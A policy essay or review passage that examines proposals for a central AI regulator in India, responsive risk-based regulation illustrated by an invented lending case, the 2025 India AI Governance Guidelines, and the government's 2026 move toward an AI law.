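Chandola does not address this criticism directly, but he writes that data infrastructure must come with adequate data protection and other safeguards, and his last two priorities concern privacy and fair representation. He presents both largely as conditions for AI to succeed, because people have to trust the systems and the systems have to work for everyone. That is often right, since patients who fear a leak will not want their hospital to share its records. It is less convincing where a company profits from the harm. A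 lender may profit from a model that wrongly rejects some poor applicants, who never find out why. Better data would reduce such mistakes, but the applicants would still need somewhere to complain. Chandola mentions the ombudsman that the 2018 task force proposed but leaves it out of his own list.

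## The case for a central AI regulator

In the governance chapter, Nandi and colleagues propose a central body that could hear such a complaint. It would enforce rules on AI and decide disputes. They also recommend that the government harmonise its AI policies, identify a regulatory approach that suits India and build international partnerships. The four recommendations fill less than two pages, so readers must work out much of the reasoning themselves.

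The recommendation on partnerships has the least to do with regulation. India needs foreign help with capacity such as computing power, and the authors want domestic governance that can support its technology agreements with the United States and its work in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. On policy, they would separate issues common to every sector from priorities specific to one, and coordinate the government's programmes for AI, supercomputing and semiconductors. Agencies have disagreed in the past, so this would require someone with authority over them, which is one reason to want a central body.

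### Why one body, and why Spain

Chandola's main argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology that companies use in every sector, so bodies that cover only part of the field are not enough. The same language model may draft a bank's letters, summarise a hospital's records and screen job applicants. If the model has a defect, the banking regulator may learn only about the problems it causes at the bank.

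AI's generality doesn't quite prove the need for a central regulator, because software is just as general and India manages without a software regulator. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, also knows far more about lending than a new AI agency would. The case for a central body is stronger in sectors with no regulator of their own, such as hiring, where someone rejected by a biased recruitment system has few places to complain.

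In the chapter's words, the body would "ensure, assess, and enforce regulatory compliance and adjudication". Assessing compliance presumably means demanding documents and testing systems. To enforce the rules, it would need the power to order changes or impose fines. As an adjudicator, it would decide disputes, such as those between a company and a person harmed by its system. The chapter does not specify the penalties, a route of appeal, or whether the body could overrule the RBI on a bank's use of AI.

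The model is Spain, which the authors describe as one of the first countries to establish an AI supervisory body. Its mandate includes oversight, regulation, coordination, training, public awareness and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, so it can both help companies comply and act against those that don't. The comparison is limited because Spain, as an EU member, has the EU's AI Act for its agency to enforce, while an Indian agency would have no AI law to apply until Parliament passed one.

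### The choice of rules

The EU regulates AI horizontally, with one law for all sectors that puts heavier duties on riskier uses. China regulates it vertically, with separate rules for particular technologies such as recommendation engines and generative AI. A horizontal law can cover products that nobody foresaw, but its categories have to be general. Vertical rules can be more precise, but a product that fits none of them goes unregulated until the government writes a new rule. For example, the EU's Act generally treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, while rules on recommendation engines and chatbots would probably not cover it.

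Nandi and colleagues note that the EU's risk-based approach has gained support, but object that its categories can be ambiguous because regulators interpret them differently. Saran and colleagues made a similar point earlier in *Moving Horizons*, adding that a system can still be risky after its developer has put substantial controls in place. The objection about ambiguity is fair against a law that leaves "high-risk" vague, but weaker against one that lists the uses it covers, as the EU's Act largely does.

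As an alternative, the chapter offers the "responsive and risk-based" regulation described in *Moving Horizons*, which draws on the work of the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. A regulator first works out what could go wrong, how likely and severe the harm is, and who is responsible. It then develops standards with businesses, users and academics, and revises them as the technology changes. It responds to each company's behaviour, starting with help and persuasion at the base of a pyramid and moving up to sanctions if these fail.

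Suppose a lender uses an AI model to decide on small loans. Its data includes few past borrowers from one region, and the model wrongly rejects many applicants from there who would have repaid. The details of this example are invented, but the order of escalation below comes from Saran and colleagues.

1. The lender regulates itself. The regulator supports it with a testing standard and representative data. The lender compares approval rates for similar applicants across regions, finds the fault, retrains the model and reopens the rejected applications.
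2. If the lender ignores the problem, an industry body orders an outside audit and threatens to expel it.
3. If that fails, a public regulator orders the lender to correct the model and compensate the applicants, and fines it if it refuses.
4. As a last resort, the regulator makes the lender stop using the model.

Many lenders would probably act at the first stage, since they lose business by turning away people who would repay. A lender might not act if it considers the region too small to justify a new model. Saran and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more when they see that the state can escalate, so the later stages can be useful even if regulators rarely reach them.

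The hard part is starting the process, because each applicant sees only their own rejection and only the lender can compare them all. Saran and colleagues want periodic audits like those in finance. These would help if they were compulsory. Applicants also keep being refused loans while the case moves up the pyramid, and neither text sets a time limit.

It is also unclear who would act at the third stage. According to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (July 2026), the RBI published draft guidance on model risk in June 2026 that expressly covers AI systems and third-party models at banks and other lenders. The RBI is the obvious regulator for this case, and a central body would have to defer to it or duplicate its work.

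### An enforcer without a law

The pyramid sets out how a regulator should treat a company that breaks a rule. It could work with one AI law or a dozen narrow ones, so it does not settle the choice between horizontal and vertical rules. On that choice, the chapter concludes only that identifying an approach suited to India "becomes important". This is a serious gap, since the chapter urges India to define its approach. A body for all sectors seems to fit horizontal rules better, although one agency could enforce several vertical ones.

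The pyramid also does little to address the authors' objection to risk categories. A regulator that decides case by case when to escalate has more discretion than one that applies a fixed list. Published criteria for each step would limit that discretion and make policy more predictable, as the authors want.

Nandi and colleagues' proposal is also hard to reconcile with their account of Indian policy. They write that India, unlike the EU and the US, does not want to regulate AI heavily and prefers "appropriate guardrails". This is the government's position, but they appear to accept it, even though they also want a regulator with enforcement powers. MeitY can create a committee by order, but a body that fines companies and decides disputes would probably need an act of Parliament, as India's competition, telecoms and securities regulators did. In *India's Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance*,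 Pandey similarly argues that the bodies the government proposed later may remain advisory without statutory backing. The licensing agency that Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023 raises the same difficulty.

The two positions can be reconciled. Under responsive regulation, most companies face only the mild measures at the base of the pyramid, which work partly because harsher ones exist. The authors could have argued that a strong regulator would let India regulate lightly, but they would then have had to admit that this would require legislation, which they never call for.

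### What the government chose instead

Ten months after the chapter appeared, the government chose to coordinate AI governance without creating a new enforcement body. MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. The committee agreed that AI cuts across sectors and noted that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies. But it thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

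| Task | Nandi and colleagues | The Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating policy | Central body | AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and advisers, with the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair |
| Expert advice | Technical capacity, but no separate body | Technology and Policy Expert Committee |
| Testing and assessment | Central body | AI Safety Institute |
| Enforcement | Central body | Ministries and sector regulators, under existing law |
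| Disputes | Central body | Companies' own complaint procedures, and sector regulators |

In the invented case, the RBI would enforce the law and the AI Safety Institute could help test the model. The lender would otherwise rely on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. The Guidelines suggest rewarding companies that adopt these measures with public certification or access to sandboxes, and making some measures compulsory as the industry matures. They also propose graded liability, under which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. This is fairly close to responsive regulation, except that each sector has its own regulator at the top of the pyramid.

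Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, had earlier written the Carnegie India paper on the government's policy shifts with Shatakratu Sahu. Defending the Guidelines, he told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that self-regulation gave developers more freedom than the EU's strict obligations while still managing the risks, as Murali Krishnan (2025) reports in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*. In the same article, a software executive argued that a Bengaluru startup could deploy an AI model for assessing borrowers faster in India than under the EU's system. That is an advantage if the model is sound, but if it has the fault in the invented case, the startup will also start wrongly rejecting borrowers sooner.

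The committee itself made a better argument, that voluntary measures can change quickly and produce evidence for binding rules later. This works only if companies report their failures honestly, so the committee proposed a national database of AI incidents where they could report harm without fear of penalties.

Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, found little of substance on accountability or liability in the committee's plan. Sinha argued that the committee identified weak enforcement of existing law as a problem but offered almost nothing to fix it, was specific only about deepfakes, and largely avoided uses such as facial recognition in public services. Most of this is fair, but the committee did recommend a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI, which could at least make enforcement more predictable.

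Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, doubts that companies would regulate themselves. She cites corruption at the former Medical Council of India and the frauds involving the software company Satyam and the jeweller Nirav Modi. These comparisons are imperfect because Satyam's auditors and Modi's bankers already worked under binding rules. Her better evidence is an assessment of AI companies' voluntary pledges to the White House. The assessment found progress on technical measures such as watermarking, but failures on consumer protection and the use of personal data without consent.

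Malhotra thinks voluntary commitments might work under five conditions:

- a competitive market, so that users can leave irresponsible companies
- innovation directed at public needs
- broad risk assessment, supported by mandatory and public incident reports
- disclosure that independent auditors check
- redress for people whom AI harms

The last two would help the rejected borrowers most, since an audit could expose the regional pattern and a complaints process would let them challenge it. The committee recommended making complaint procedures mandatory, but said little about how independent they should be or what remedies they should offer. Malhotra's claim that the Guidelines leave redress entirely to the companies' discretion is therefore slightly too strong.

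### The turn towards an AI law

At first the government kept to this position. In December 2025 S. Krishnan of MeitY said the government would avoid new laws on AI unless they were absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025).

In April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body for coordinating ministries, with an expert committee to support it. These are broadly the two bodies the Guidelines had proposed. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by the end of the month the group was preparing to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The group was designed to coordinate policy under existing law, so its plan to seek a new law gives some support to the chapter's view that coordination is not enough.

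Vaishnaw was more direct in June, when he said there was "a requirement for a new law", according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). Later that month, Anshu (2026) reported in Business Standard's Hindi edition that the government planned a risk framework and a bill that might reach Parliament within the year. The framework was meant to give the central government legal authority to hold someone accountable when an AI tool or service broke the rules. The argument for a central regulator is similar, since sector regulators can act only within their own fields.

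By 3 July, Krishnan had come to support separate legislation. He said officials could prepare a draft but that he could not comment on when a law would emerge, DT Next reported. On 9 July he said the ministry would consult different groups and begin drafting, according to Nadkarni's (2026) August *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. She wrote that the law's form, scope and relationship to existing legislation were still undecided.

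Officials publicly attributed the change mainly to the age of the IT Act and the spread of deepfakes. Both problems already existed in December, when Krishnan preferred existing law. Cyber risk may explain the timing better. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, linked the plan to cyber threats as well as deepfakes. In early June the RBI had given banks until the end of the month to assess their exposure to cyber risks from frontier AI, the most capable models. Nadkarni had reported in July that one of the RBI's deputy governors said regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

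When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on 8 October, he called safety its most important subject. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). His "techno-legal" approach means building legal requirements into the technology, for example by having software label synthetic video automatically. This approach suits labelling better than lending, because software can measure a gap in approval rates between regions, but someone still has to decide whether the gap is unfair and make the lender act.

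Sector regulators are already writing AI rules, ahead of an AI law. On 30 October, the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications (Rai 2026, *TRAI & AI*). If an AI law creates a central body, that body will have to accommodate the sector regulators' rules.

The consultation paper had still not appeared in early December. The ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI, and Hindustan Times also linked it to global concerns about AI and encryption. The government had by then accepted the need for a law, but in October Vaishnaw spoke about safety, skills and the role of industry without saying who would enforce the law.
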